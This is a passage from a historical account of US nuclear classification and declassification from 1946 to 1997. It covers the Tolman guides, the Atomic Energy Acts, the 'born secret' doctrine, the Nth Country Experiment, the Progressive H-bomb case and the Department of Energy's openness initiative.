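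In the same report the members suggested that the Army declassify a few carefully chosen fields as a whole, so that nobody would have to review each paper in them. The Army had accepted declassification by field for other wartime research in November 1945, but for atomic energy it insisted on reviewing each document. Manley blamed a growing panic, in which many people wanted complete secrecy for anything remotely connected with "the Atom". Officials recognised no unclassified areas of atomic research until September 1948, so reviewers had to spend time on papers from harmless fields until then.

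### Secret rules about secrets

The first classification guide was dated 30 March 1946. The committee had advised against giving the whole guide to everyone who used it, because a complete list of the project's topics would also give an overall picture of the project. The Army therefore issued it in parts. Quist lists six versions: one for general use, one for Responsible Reviewers, and one each for the electromagnetic process, the diffusion process, the plutonium project and weapons. (OSTI mentions four by the end of March, so two probably came later.)

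All six versions of the guide listed the same topics for immediate release and the same topics that were to stay secret across several parts of the project. The remaining sections differed, so a reviewer of diffusion papers received the detailed restrictions on diffusion but not those on weapons. The weapons version contained everything in the other five.

The new limits were classified, unlike those set by the Smyth Report, so a physicist outside the project could not look them up. People inside the project could get the guides for their own fields, which helped them write papers that would pass review. The press release of February 1946 explained the committee's general views, but the government did not declassify the reports until the 1970s, according to FAS's *Tolman Reports on Declassification Now Online*. Manley thought some of this secrecy was unavoidable, because an exact definition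 of what must stay secret would itself reveal secrets.

### "Truly a guide"

At first the Army allowed publication only of items that the guide specifically listed as unclassified. Several scientists objected that the committee had intended to give broad guidance and let reviewers settle the details.

On 11 July 1946, Manley, by then a Responsible Reviewer, put the objection to Nichols in a letter that Quist quotes. The guide, he wrote, could be either "a body of law" covering every possible point, which someone with no scientific background could apply, or "truly a guide", a basis for competent people to use their judgement consistently. Nichols's deputy, Colonel E. E. Kirkpatrick, replied on 22 July that reviewing scientific documents would always require "a high degree of professional competence", and reviewers' judgement became an essential part of the process.

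The Army and Manley disagreed about how to handle information the guide did not mention. No committee could list every fact that thousands of scientists might discover, so under the Army's approach most new findings would have stayed secret because nobody had anticipated them. Manley's approach avoided this, but reviewers could reach different answers.

Manley's article includes several questions that no list could have settled:

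- Outsiders know a nuclear constant to within 10%, and the project has measured it to within 2%. Reviewers had to decide whether to withhold the better value, and whether publishing even a rough one would give it official approval.
- A fact may be harmless by itself but more revealing when readers know which laboratory was interested in it. On the other hand, a capable rival might see its value without that clue.
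- Some people thought that collecting scattered public facts in one book did more damage than publishing them separately. Manley doubted this, since an active competitor could make its own collection.
- A series of steps may lead to a secret, though none of them is worth classifying alone. Reviewers disagreed about how many of these steps to protect as a "buffer area".

Groves set up a committee of four Senior Responsible Reviewers at the end of July to keep such decisions consistent. Manley covered weapons, while Warren Johnson, Willard Libby and Robert Thornton covered reactors, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation. After their first meeting, in August, they told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information" and that trying to keep them secret for even a year or two was bad for the country. This went further than the Tolman Committee, which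 had accepted that there could be good reasons for secrecy over five or ten years.

### Five hundred documents

By the end of 1946 the Army had declassified about 500 documents. They included a 1943 paper on formulas for scattering experiments and another on the efficiency of a type of particle accelerator. Many scientists outside the project dismissed the output as insignificant. OSTI is more sympathetic, noting that the senior reviewers had worked hard to study complex subjects and prepare detailed guides.

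Both views are reasonable. The procedure had been running for only about eight months, but 500 papers was a small number for a project of that size. The refusal rate would better measure how strict the reviewers were, and the earliest figures, from 1947, suggest they were not very strict. That year about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000. Directors may have submitted only the easy cases, but the figures suggest that the main limits on output were how many papers reached the reviewers and how fast they could read them.

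### The Atomic Energy Act

Meanwhile, Congress was writing a law that took a different approach. McMahon's first draft, introduced on 20 December 1945, would have left basic scientific information free and restricted only "related technical information". According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, legislators found it difficult to draw a line between the two. The Tolman Committee had managed by sorting topics one at a time, which a short clause in a statute could not do.

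In February 1946 Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring to the press. Igor Gouzenko, a defector in Canada, had exposed the ring. Wellerstein writes that Groves was not very worried, since he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important, but the spy scare badly damaged the campaign against secrecy. In April a Senate committee added strict controls on information to McMahon's bill. The House then added compulsory FBI investigations for people with access to secret data and raised the maximum penalty to death. Truman signed the bill on 1 August.

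The U.S. Congress, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, defined Restricted Data as "all data" on any of three subjects:

- the manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of fissile material
- the use of fissile material to produce power.

The only exception was data that the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

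Restricted Data, unlike ordinary military secrets, does not need an official to classify it. Information that fits the definition is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person discovers it without government money or help. Lawyers and officials call this doctrine "born secret" or "born classified". Ten days before Truman signed the Act, Kirkpatrick had assured Manley that reviewers could use their judgement on matters the guide did not cover. Congress now put the opposite default into law, so that a fact within the three subjects stayed secret unless the Commission had released it.

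Congress may not have intended this. Wellerstein says the clause was the last of several awkward attempts to let the Commission enforce secrecy without making information inherently secret. If so, the drafting failed. Quist still sees a rationale for the result, since a new discovery might be so important to national security that it needed protection at once.

Congress also told the Commission to encourage the spread of scientific and technical information, because the free exchange of ideas and criticism was "essential to scientific progress". McMahon defended the contradiction by arguing that looking for a policy between the two extremes would produce rational discussion. However, the law penalized people for disclosing information but not for withholding too much. A person who disclosed Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if a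 jury recommended it. Someone who only had reason to believe that the disclosure would help a foreign nation could get ten years.

In the Act, Congress prohibited any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until it had declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards against destructive uses were in place. Class III had also made release depend on a safer world, but Congress improved on it by specifying who would decide that the condition had been met and how they would announce it. By September 1946, however, Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator at the United Nations, had told Truman that international control was nowhere in sight.

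### Why the standard was hard to meet

The Tolman Committee put elementary reactor theory in Class I because it would benefit American students and engineers and had little direct military application. But the theory also concerns the production of fissile material, and foreign physicists could learn from it too. Under the committee's criteria, a reviewer could accept that small harm in return for a large benefit. Read literally, the Atomic Energy Act ruled this out, because the Commission had to find that publication would have no adverse effect.

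The Commission's second Director of Classification said that such a finding was hard to reach. For almost any technical fact, someone can usually imagine a rival who would gain a little from it. Declassifying Restricted Data also required the approval of the five commissioners. In *Declassifying Classified Information*, Quist finds it unsurprising that they released relatively little under the 1946 Act.

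The Commission could have read the standard less literally. Security depends partly on a country's own scientific progress, so publishing information that helps Americans more than their rivals might strengthen the common defence overall. By 1950 the Commission was using a test of this kind for information that its firmer rules did not cover. But an official who took this view had to defend it under a statute that mentioned only harm. In 1954 Congress replaced the wording with an easier standard, "without undue risk".

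Reviewers could still clear documents under the strict standard. The Commission adopted the Army's declassification system at its first meeting in Oak Ridge, in November 1946, and took over the project on 1 January 1947. The guides already listed many topics as releasable, so a reviewer could clear a paper that covered only those topics without asking the commissioners to declassify a new fact. The Commission was therefore able to release a thousand documents in 1947 while adding little to the list of facts that anyone was free to publish.

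## 1947 to 1979: release for industry and diplomacy, and the limits of control

The 1946 Act directed the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage the spread of scientific information, but its test for declassifying a fact referred only to the harm that publication could do. Within three years the five commissioners had adopted a policy of weighing the benefits of each release as well. In a 1949 statement, which Quist reprints, the Commission said that how secret a fact should be depended on weighing its value to hostile interests against the value the United States could expect from spreading it.

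By 1950 the Commission had turned this into three fixed rules and a question. Weapons information stayed secret, basic science was free unless it related directly to weapons, and nobody could exchange information on industrial uses with other nations until there was international control. For everything else, officials asked whether a release would help the American programme more than a potential enemy's.

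Because the question was comparative, a measurement that saved a Soviet laboratory a month could be declassified if it saved American laboratories a year. The commissioners argued that the country's main assets were experienced companies, knowledgeable scientists and technical momentum. Many of these, they said, lay outside the Commission and depended on access to information. They added that the public had to be able to judge its officials. Smyth was one of the five commissioners by then, and *Declassifying Classified Information* notes his particular interest in declassification.

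The question was weak because it covered only one rival, the Soviet Union. A third country might learn a great deal from a fact that the Soviets would learn nothing from. Few people worried about that in 1950, but by 1974 the Commission's list of factors included whether a release might help other nations develop a nuclear capability.

The Commission also stopped reading every paper. From 1948, laboratory directors could release reports in listed fields where secrets were unlikely. More than half of the technical papers that the Commission's laboratories published in 1949 came out this way, without formal review. The Tolman Committee had asked for something similar in 1946. In mid-1949 the Commission moved declassification from the office responsible for spreading information to a new Director of Classification, partly because that office had a conflict of interest.

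Officials were not supposed to keep documents secret to avoid embarrassment, but they sometimes did. Quist cites a 1995 federal inquiry, which found that in 1947 and 1948 Commission officials had told classification staff to hold back documents about wartime radiation experiments on people. The officials' reasons included "public relations" and "legal suits".

### Keeping three countries in step

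Britain and Canada shared many of the wartime secrets, so either could undo an American decision to keep something secret by publishing it first. The Commission sent both countries its declassification guide, which both adopted. Officials from the three governments held their first joint conference on classification in November 1947 and revised the guide together. They met about once a year until the sixth conference, in April 1953, and much less often after that. The tenth conference was in July 1974.

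The three governments found it easier to agree on what to publish than to share what was still secret. They discussed a technical exchange in December 1947, but the Commission did not tell its congressional oversight committee until the following summer, and some members of Congress doubted that the law allowed the exchange. After the Commission learned in February 1950 that Fuchs had been a Soviet spy, the exchange shrank drastically, but the classification conferences continued.

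### "Without undue risk"

Eisenhower had complained in 1952 that the Smyth Report revealed too much. As president he wanted American companies to build nuclear power stations and other countries to share in the peaceful uses of the atom, a policy he called Atoms for Peace. Both aims required publishing nuclear information on a scale that the 1946 Act made difficult.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which became law on 30 August, kept almost the same definition of Restricted Data but changed the test for releasing such data. The Commission could now declassify whatever it could publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The word "undue" allowed officials to accept some risk for a good enough reason, roughly as the Commission had done since 1949.

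The Commission also created a cheaper security clearance, which required only a check of government files and gave access to Restricted Data classified as Confidential, the lowest level. Officials could therefore help a company by downgrading a report from Secret to Confidential, without publishing it.

The Act led to another category, which officials later named Formerly Restricted Data. The armed forces needed to know how to use atomic weapons, and putting everyone concerned through the Commission's own clearance process was impractical. The Commission and the Defense Department could now jointly remove information from Restricted Data if it related mainly to the military use of atomic weapons and the military could protect it like any other defence secret. Despite the name, the information is still classified, and it cannot go to another country without a formal agreement.

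Both agencies have to agree before anyone can publish Formerly Restricted Data, and the president decides if they cannot. Publication must not pose an "unreasonable risk", which Quist takes to be a slightly more lenient standard than "undue risk". The wording may be more lenient, but the standard is not obviously easier to meet, because two agencies have to consent instead of one.

### Reactors at Geneva, 1955

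The release of reactor science began in October 1954, when American, British and Canadian officials met at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory, and agreed on what they could declassify or downgrade. In April 1955 the Commission began declassifying most information about civilian reactors, and in July it issued a new guide. In August the United Nations held its first International Conference on the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy in Geneva. The Harwell agreement made available much of the technical information that the Americans presented there. Quist reports that reviewers went through about 11,000 documents for the conference.

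A separate review at Oak Ridge covered reports that might be useful to companies. Between April 1955 and February 1956, 35 scientists and engineers examined 30,773 Secret reports. They declassified 10,916, downgraded 8,574 to Confidential and kept more than 11,000 Secret. After another change to the guide, about 80 reviewers examined 18,677 more in 1957 and declassified nearly half.

The government had commercial and diplomatic reasons to release nuclear research. Companies could not design power stations without the reports, and the president could hardly offer the world peaceful nuclear technology while withholding the science. There was also less reason for secrecy, because a civilian reactor is not a weapon.

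But reactors make plutonium. The new guides declassified almost all the basic chemistry and practical technology of processing spent fuel, except for details specific to military and production reactors. By January 1960 nearly all information on isolating and handling plutonium was unclassified. The Commission wanted this for a power industry that would use plutonium as fuel, but Quist points out that the same technology also separates plutonium for weapons. Groves had kept much of this chemistry out of the Smyth Report. Applying the Commission's question of 1950 would not have stopped the release, since the Soviet Union had been making plutonium for a decade, but countries without a bomb stood to learn more from it.

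### Fusion, 1958

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei together. It powers the hydrogen bomb, and physicists hoped to control it and generate electricity. The United States and Britain approved a joint declassification guide for controlled fusion in January 1958. On 30 August, two days before the second Geneva conference opened, they announced that they had declassified all research on it. (Quist puts the announcement and the conference in 1957, but the conference met in September 1958.)

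Industry had much less to do with this decision, because nobody was close to building a fusion power station. The timing suggests that the two governments wanted something impressive to show at Geneva. Their secrecy was also of little use against the Soviet Union, which had its own fusion programme. Kurchatov had described some of it to British scientists in a lecture at Harwell in April 1956, and after that the Western governments looked more secretive than Moscow.

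Fusion weapons stayed secret, but the boundary between them and civilian research later moved. Nobody had built a laser in 1958, but by 1974 physicists were trying to produce fusion with lasers, and the Commission was revising its classification guidance for that work. New research could raise questions of secrecy even after governments had declassified a whole field.

### Centrifuges, 1960

By contrast, the Commission chose secrecy for the gas centrifuge, a spinning machine that separates uranium isotopes. The centrifuge had got no further than a pilot plant during the war, but by the late 1950s it looked much more promising. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, repeated that work in an unclassified project at the University of Virginia. In 1960 the Commission adopted a classification guide for centrifuges, after coordinating its policy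 with Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. It needed their cooperation because centrifuge work was also going on in Europe, so American secrecy alone would have achieved little.

The most likely motive was fear of new nuclear powers. France tested its first bomb early in 1960, and American analysts were already asking which country would be next. A centrifuge plant could be smaller than a gaseous diffusion plant and easier to hide. American companies had little immediate use for the technology because the government's diffusion plants already supplied enriched uranium. Publishing therefore offered less benefit than it had for civilian reactors, and the risk was growing.

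A review panel reaffirmed the policy in 1967 and extended it to "any other method of isotope separation" that showed a reasonable potential for producing fissile material in quantity. A scientist could therefore start work on a new method in the open and have it become secret once it looked likely to succeed. The Tolman classes, by contrast, had provided for information to become less secret over time.

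Commercial pressure eventually loosened the restrictions. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany formed a uranium enrichment company, URENCO, and in 1972 they asked for more relaxed guidance. Two years later they declassified some of their technology but labelled it "Restricted", which still required a clearance, but a less demanding one. In 1978 the United States did much the same to reduce the cost of building a centrifuge plant in Ohio, which it later cancelled.

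### The Nth Country Experiment

After the French test, analysts spoke of the "Nth country problem" because they did not know how many states would build a bomb, or which ones. The Livermore laboratory in California, which designed weapons for the Commission, set out to learn how far published science would take such a state. The question, as quoted by the Nuclear Museum, was whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible weapon design using only unclassified technology.

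The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation in Washington, has published the surviving records, which are heavily censored. The experiment began in the spring of 1964 with David Pipkorn and David Dobson, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use open literature and the laboratory's computing support, but no classified information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint by looking surprised.

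The three physicists nevertheless needed security clearances, because any weapon design they worked out from library books would be born secret.

Livermore had expected the project to last a year, but it took three. Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing officials at the Commission, the CIA, the State Department and elsewhere, in the style of a television news programme. A State Department notice described the result as a "workable" design. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the summary report, did not think just any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory hired selectively, and he ranked these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

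Wellerstein, in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment* (2012), describes the report as an official finding that there were essentially no secrets left in designing nuclear weapons. That is a fair description of the main result, but the physicists only had to produce a design on paper, which other experts judged. They did not have to build anything or obtain fissile material, which the National Security Archive calls the most significant barrier. Frank also told audiences that a stolen set of blueprints might convey some basic facts, but knowledge and understanding were much harder to transfer.

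The experiment is still the closest anyone has come to testing the 1945 benchmark of 15 scientists in a college laboratory. Livermore gave far fewer people a much harder task and more time. The participants also had advantages that nobody outside the project had in early 1945. They knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of technical literature, some of it on reactors.

Frank said the only unclassified facts about the experiment were that the physicists had used open sources and that they had succeeded. Reviewers at the Department of Energy have since withheld even the list of publications the physicists read. Every item on the list was public, but the list would show which publications were useful.

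### One year or five

In late 1969 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set up a Task Force on Secrecy under the physicist Frederick Seitz. Its nine members included Edward Teller, a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb. The task force looked mainly at scientific and technical secrets across the Defense Department. In July 1970 the Defense Science Board (1970) sent the Pentagon the task force's report, which called for "major surgery".

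The task force guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised the Pentagon not to count on more than one year for vital information. The report's summary is more pessimistic, saying that classified information is unlikely to remain secure for as long as five years. Neither estimate was based on a count of actual secrets.

The members recommended that:

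- officials justify each decision to classify in writing and set an expiry date, usually between one and five years away
- most research and early development be open, with secrecy concentrated on detailed designs and manufacturing techniques
- the Pentagon reduce or end secrecy once a weapon was in service
- reviewers go through all existing classified material, if possible within two years.

The task force made exceptions for war plans, intelligence sources and the weaknesses of weapons in use. Under the existing schedule, much of the technical information classified Top Secret took twelve years to become public. The task force thought that the amount of classified technical information could fall by as much as 90%, and that officials would protect the rest better. Some members favoured complete openness, even if no other country followed, but the group agreed that this was impractical.

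The task force gave three examples to show that openness speeds up technology. American microwave electronics and computing had improved greatly after the government released wartime research in 1946, reactor research had accelerated "remarkably" after the declassifications of the mid-1950s, and transistors had developed largely in the open. The examples are plausible, but the task force did not look for cases where openness had made little difference, and all three fields had other advantages, including plenty of money.

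The task force's main evidence that secrecy fails was that the Soviet Union had quickly learned about the wartime bomb project, and that Britain and China had built hydrogen bombs without long delays. It wrote that secrecy works far better against "restrained friends or against incompetents", and that neither was a serious threat. The task force overlooked the countries the centrifuge policy was meant to slow down, which were competent but had fewer spies and less money than the Soviet Union. Such a country might still need a decade to discover a secret that the Soviet Union could learn within a year.

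The proposal for short, fixed time limits did not last. In 1974 the Pentagon's director of research and engineering wrote that there could be "no magic formula" for the number of years before declassification. Restricted Data already had no expiry date, and in 1982 a presidential order abolished automatic declassification for ordinary defence secrets, on the grounds that most secrets lose their sensitivity through events that nobody can predict.

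### A document a minute

The Commission began its own review of classified documents in July 1971, a month after newspapers started to publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Commission wanted to be sure that it was not keeping documents classified unnecessarily. By the end of 1978, reviewers had examined about 2.8 million documents and declassified 52% of them.

At Los Alamos in early 1973, about 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days. Each person reviewed around 470 documents a day, or nearly one a minute over an eight-hour day. The Commission normally required two reviews before declassifying a document, but here it required only one. Many of the reviewers were technical experts with no training in classification, and some judged documents outside their own fields.

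In May 1978 Dmitri Rotow, who had no clearance, found a report with significant weapon design information in the open section of the Los Alamos library. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's classification duties, rechecked about 2,000 weapons reports, chosen by title, and reclassified about 100. A year later Rotow found another such report. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in its summary *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979) that one very sensitive document had been publicly available from July 1975 to May 1979, and that nobody had recorded who read or copied it.

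*DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979) reported an error rate of about 6% in one group of documents that officials rechecked. The Department estimated a rate of 1% to 3% for the whole programme, or between 15,000 and 44,000 documents. It decided to protect all the programme's documents as if they were still classified, and to review them again. This could keep new readers from seeing the documents, but anyone who had already made a copy would still have it.

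### The Progressive

By the time Rotow found the second report, he was looking for evidence in a court case about whether the government could stop *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Wisconsin, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. In 1950, the Commission had persuaded *Scientific American* to change an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the magazine burned 3,000 printed copies. *The Progressive* refused to cooperate.

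Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training and no clearance, had spent six months reading public material, visiting weapons plants and interviewing government employees with the Department of Energy's permission. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy was preventing a proper debate on nuclear weapons. In February 1979 the magazine sent his article to the Department and asked it to check the facts. Officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors declined, and on 8 March the government sued.

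The Morland case was the first serious test of the "born secret" doctrine against a publisher. The Justice Department argued that some of Morland's information had never been published, and that even public facts could become subject to classification when "drawn together, synthesized and collated" into something dangerous. It did not need to prove that he had stolen anything. Declassification reviewers had argued over the same idea in the 1940s, and now the government wanted a court to enforce it against a private citizen.

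The magazine's lawyers replied that the information was already public and that the First Amendment barred the government from stopping publication on the basis of conjecture. The lawyers accepted security clearances to see the government's secret evidence but could not discuss it with their clients. Morland and the editors refused clearances because the conditions would have restricted what they could publish, so they never saw much of the case against them.

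Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction on 26 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), he accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and skilled scientists. But he found that it contained vital concepts missing from the public literature and could help a medium-sized country "to by-pass blind alleys". Goldschmidt had made the same point about the Smyth Report. Warren also saw no plausible reason why people needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

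He then compared the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the error. If he wrongly allowed it, that might lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He gave great weight to how bad the outcome could be and very little to how likely it was. The government had claimed only that publication would increase the risk that more countries would get the weapon, or get it sooner. A judge who reasons this way could suppress almost any publication with a remote connection to a large enough catastrophe.

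Warren did not want to set the precedent. Before issuing the injunction, he offered the two sides a five-member mediation panel of two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge. The editors refused to negotiate over their rights, and Warren said he was disappointed, according to The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979).

### Secrets on the shelf

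Both sides agreed that one of the two weapons reports Rotow had found on the open shelves at Los Alamos contained all three concepts that the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the government had published the secret itself.

In June, Warren rejected the request in his second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He held that accidentally declassifying the reports did not put them in the public domain "from a legal point of view", and that the government could still prevent further release. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had seen them. He also distinguished Morland's complete account from newspaper and magazine articles that discussed the concepts vaguely or speculatively.

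The ruling makes more sense as a way to limit further damage than as a way to keep the secret from foreign governments. A forgotten report in one library reaches far fewer people than a magazine, but a foreign government could send someone to a library more easily than it could recruit a spy.

Official statements in the lawsuit also confirmed that Morland was right, as physicists at the government's Argonne laboratory complained in a letter to Senator John Glenn. The Department classified the letter, but a student newspaper in California printed it. In August Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote an 18-page letter to another senator setting out what he had deduced about the bomb, and sent copies to newspapers.

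The *Madison Press Connection*, a small Wisconsin paper, published Hansen's letter on 16 September 1979. The government dropped its suit the next day, saying the case no longer had a purpose because an injunction against one magazine could not protect information another publication had printed.

Babcock and O'Toole (1979) reported in the Washington Post article *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* that officials had found significant similarities between Hansen's letter and the government's secret court filings, and suspected a leak. The government said some of those filings were more sensitive than Morland's article. If officials were right, their attempt to protect the secret had helped to spread it. Some Justice Department lawyers thought any criminal case would be weak because the government had admitted accidentally declassifying many of the same secrets. In 1980 the department announced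 it would not prosecute.

### What the case left undecided

On 1 October 1979, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* with a one-word order. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

No higher court therefore decided whether Congress can make information secret when a private person has produced it without access to government secrets. Warren had upheld the law as it applied to Morland, but only in a trial court's preliminary ruling. The appeal might also have settled whether a collection of public facts can become Restricted Data. That question matters to anyone who compiles technical literature and, more recently, to people asking whether the born secret doctrine could cover what an AI system produces.

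The government kept the law and continued to claim the power to classify privately generated information. In June 2001, the Department of Energy classified such information about SILEX, a process for separating isotopes with lasers, according to the Project on Government Secrecy's *Selected Energy Department Documents on Secrecy and Security Policy*.

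## 1993 to 1997: the Department of Energy's openness programme

American officials had designed nuclear secrecy mainly to keep information from the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991. By January 1993 Washington and Moscow had agreed to cut their strategic nuclear forces by 60 to 70%, according to the Belfer Center lecture *Democratizing the U.S. Department of Energy*. Much of the Department of Energy's secrecy had lost its purpose, because information such as how much plutonium the United States had made would have helped Soviet war planners but not a small country trying to build its first bomb.

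At home, the Department was closing its weapons plants and starting to clean them up. Government investigations in the late 1980s had found serious safety and environmental problems there, and people living nearby wanted to know what had leaked. Time ran a cover story headlined "They Lied to Us". James Watkins, Secretary of Energy under the first President Bush, acknowledged that the Department had been too secretive about health and safety data. In a 1992 survey on the clean-up, the Department's headquarters scored lower for public trust than every institution except Congress. The Department needed that trust because it would soon have to choose sites for radioactive waste and move the waste through many towns.

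The Department of Energy's *Classification Policy Study* (1993), which Watkins's staff finished in July 1992, recommended a full review of what the Department classified. Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's first Secretary of Energy, made the idea public policy.

### The announcement of 7 December 1993

O'Leary (1993), in *Openness*, the text of her remarks at a press conference in Washington, announced what she called the largest declassification in the Department's history. She made four main disclosures:

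- The United States had carried out 204 nuclear tests in secret, about a fifth of its total.
- It had made about 89 tonnes of plutonium for weapons between 1945 and 1988. Of its present stocks, 33.5 tonnes were at sites in six states, among them Hanford and Rocky Flats, near Denver.
- The Department gave the total amount of mercury that weapons work at Oak Ridge had used. People already knew that the plant had lost about 750,000 pounds of it, much of it into a creek. (O'Leary said tons, but the Department's later guide gives pounds.)
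- About 80% of the secret research on inertial confinement fusion, which includes the laser experiments that had worried the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, was now open.

The secret tests ran from 1963 to 1990, and 36 of them accidentally released radioactive particles, according to *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1993). O'Leary said officials had kept the tests secret so that the Soviets would not monitor them. People who followed the subject had expected about half as many secret tests.

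The fusion release best shows how O'Leary decided what to declassify. Edward Teller had written to her four times asking for it, because European scientists could discuss such work freely and Americans could not. She released 80% of the information and withheld the rest because it might help a country trying to build weapons. She wanted this to be the benchmark for releasing scientific information in general.

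She called the announcement a toe in the tub and said it left out the stock of highly enriched uranium, the size of the arsenal and the amount of plutonium each site had made each year. She also promised that within two years she would cut the average wait for a reply under the Freedom of Information Act from 18 months to three.

O'Leary could move quickly because the Atomic Energy Act let the Department declassify much Restricted Data without asking anyone else. The Department needed the Pentagon's agreement to release Formerly Restricted Data, such as the size of the arsenal, and this information came out much more slowly.

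### The radiation experiments

At the same press conference, O'Leary also took questions about plutonium experiments on people, though she could not yet answer them fully. An Albuquerque newspaper had just published an exposé about 18 people whom government researchers had injected with plutonium decades earlier to find out how quickly the body excretes it. O'Leary said the experiments had left her "appalled, shocked and deeply saddened", and that by present standards the patients could not have given informed consent. She withheld the names that were still secret until the Department could consult the families.

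News of radiation tests on people overshadowed the nuclear tests. The Roanoke Times' *Nuclear Silence Is Broken* (1993), an Associated Press report, mentioned about 800 such tests in its first sentence, an early estimate. By July 1995 the Department had documented 435 studies going back to the Second World War, and it put some 250,000 pages of records online. That October, Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments published its findings. It found that officials had withheld documents in 1947 and 1948 for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity.

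Classification had therefore helped to hide wrongdoing in the 1940s, but it was not the main obstacle to disclosure by the 1990s. In its guide to the programme, the Department of Energy (1997) said that little about the experiments was classified. O'Leary pointed out that newspapers had discussed them in 1986. Most of the records were lost in a filing system that nobody could search, and the Department had to assign people to find them. O'Leary was careful not to condemn every study. Her assistant secretary Tara O'Toole, who had seen only some of the records, believed that most of the 800 studies had met the consent standards of their time.

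### The releases of 1994 to 1997

O'Leary held a second press conference on 27 June 1994. The Federation of American Scientists counted 119 new declassification decisions, accompanied by hundreds of pages of fact sheets. The released information covered the quantity and location of highly enriched uranium and the size of the weapons stockpile up to 1961. *New details on nuclear weapons program bared*, in Chemical and Engineering News, also mentions the disclosure that the United States had once tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium. In December the Department published a list of every American nuclear test.

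The Department of Energy's *DOE Openness Initiative* lists three more press conferences. At one, on 6 February 1996, O'Leary made commitments that led to a full history of American enriched uranium. Officials dated that history January 2001 but released it only after the Federation of American Scientists requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. At her last press conference, on 15 January 1997, she released a Russian list of Soviet nuclear tests.

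Her successor, Federico Peña, held the fifth press conference on 22 December 1997. According to the Department of Energy's *Openness Press Conference Fact Sheets* (1997), his releases included films of weapons tests, the exact yields of 11 tests from the 1960s, and details of three barter deals in which Britain supplied 5.4 tonnes of plutonium for tritium and enriched uranium. He also put more than 270,000 pages from Hanford online, roughly doubling the number of declassified pages on the Department's website.

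One of the Hanford papers was a 1962 study of whether to build an artificial lake for contaminated water instead of discharging it into the Columbia River. The study concluded that the lake was not worth the cost. Many papers like this had no obvious connection to national security. The Department of Energy explained that officials had classified them because a reader could have used them to estimate how much plutonium Hanford made. Once O'Leary had published the total, that reason no longer applied. In a later edition of its list of declassified facts, the Department said that declassifying a single fact can open a large number of documents.

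### Who chose the topics

O'Leary added public demand for the information to the Tolman Committee's tests of scientific value and military danger. After the first announcement, the Department held 28 public meetings around the country, and more than 1,000 people responded. Staff sorted their comments into six groups, ranging from public health to nonproliferation.

People who lived near the plants wanted data on leaks to judge the risk to their health. Historians and journalists wanted faster reviews and better indexes. Arms control groups wanted to know how many warheads the country had. Hardly anyone asked for weapon designs, and the participants generally agreed that the Department should keep protecting them. This made the programme easier to run, since the information people most wanted was mostly not the most dangerous.

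The Department could not always follow these preferences. Courts and Congress also demanded documents, often with deadlines, and those demands came first.

In June 1994 the Department of Energy published a list of Restricted Data declassification decisions, which it updated in later editions. The 1996 edition, *Drawing Back the Curtain of Secrecy*, covered decisions from 1946 to January 1996. Unlike the Army's 1946 guides, the list was public, so anyone could check whether a fact had been released and roughly when. It did not identify what was still secret, and most of the detailed guides remained classified. But a historian who wanted a document could use the list to argue that the facts in the document had already been declassified.

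### "High fences around narrow areas"

O'Leary asked the National Academy of Sciences for an outside opinion, and a committee of its research arm, the National Research Council, reported in the summer of 1995. *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* put the Department's classified holdings at about 280 million pages, a figure the committee considered very uncertain. Reviewing them by the usual methods would take almost 9,000 person-years, which works out at about 125 pages per reviewer per working day. In 1973 the reviewers at Los Alamos had each gone through hundreds of documents a day, and some documents they declassified by mistake ended up on open library shelves.

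The Department's backlog was also growing, because its staff were creating classified documents faster than they released old ones. The direct cost of the system was nearly $100 million a year. The committee thought the indirect costs, in lost productivity and accountability, were probably several times larger, but it had no good way to measure them.

The committee blamed overclassification on incentives as much as on rules. Officials seldom suffer for wrongly keeping a document classified, but wrongly releasing a secret may do permanent damage. The committee wanted the Department to count openness in performance reviews and to make people who favoured secrecy prove their case.

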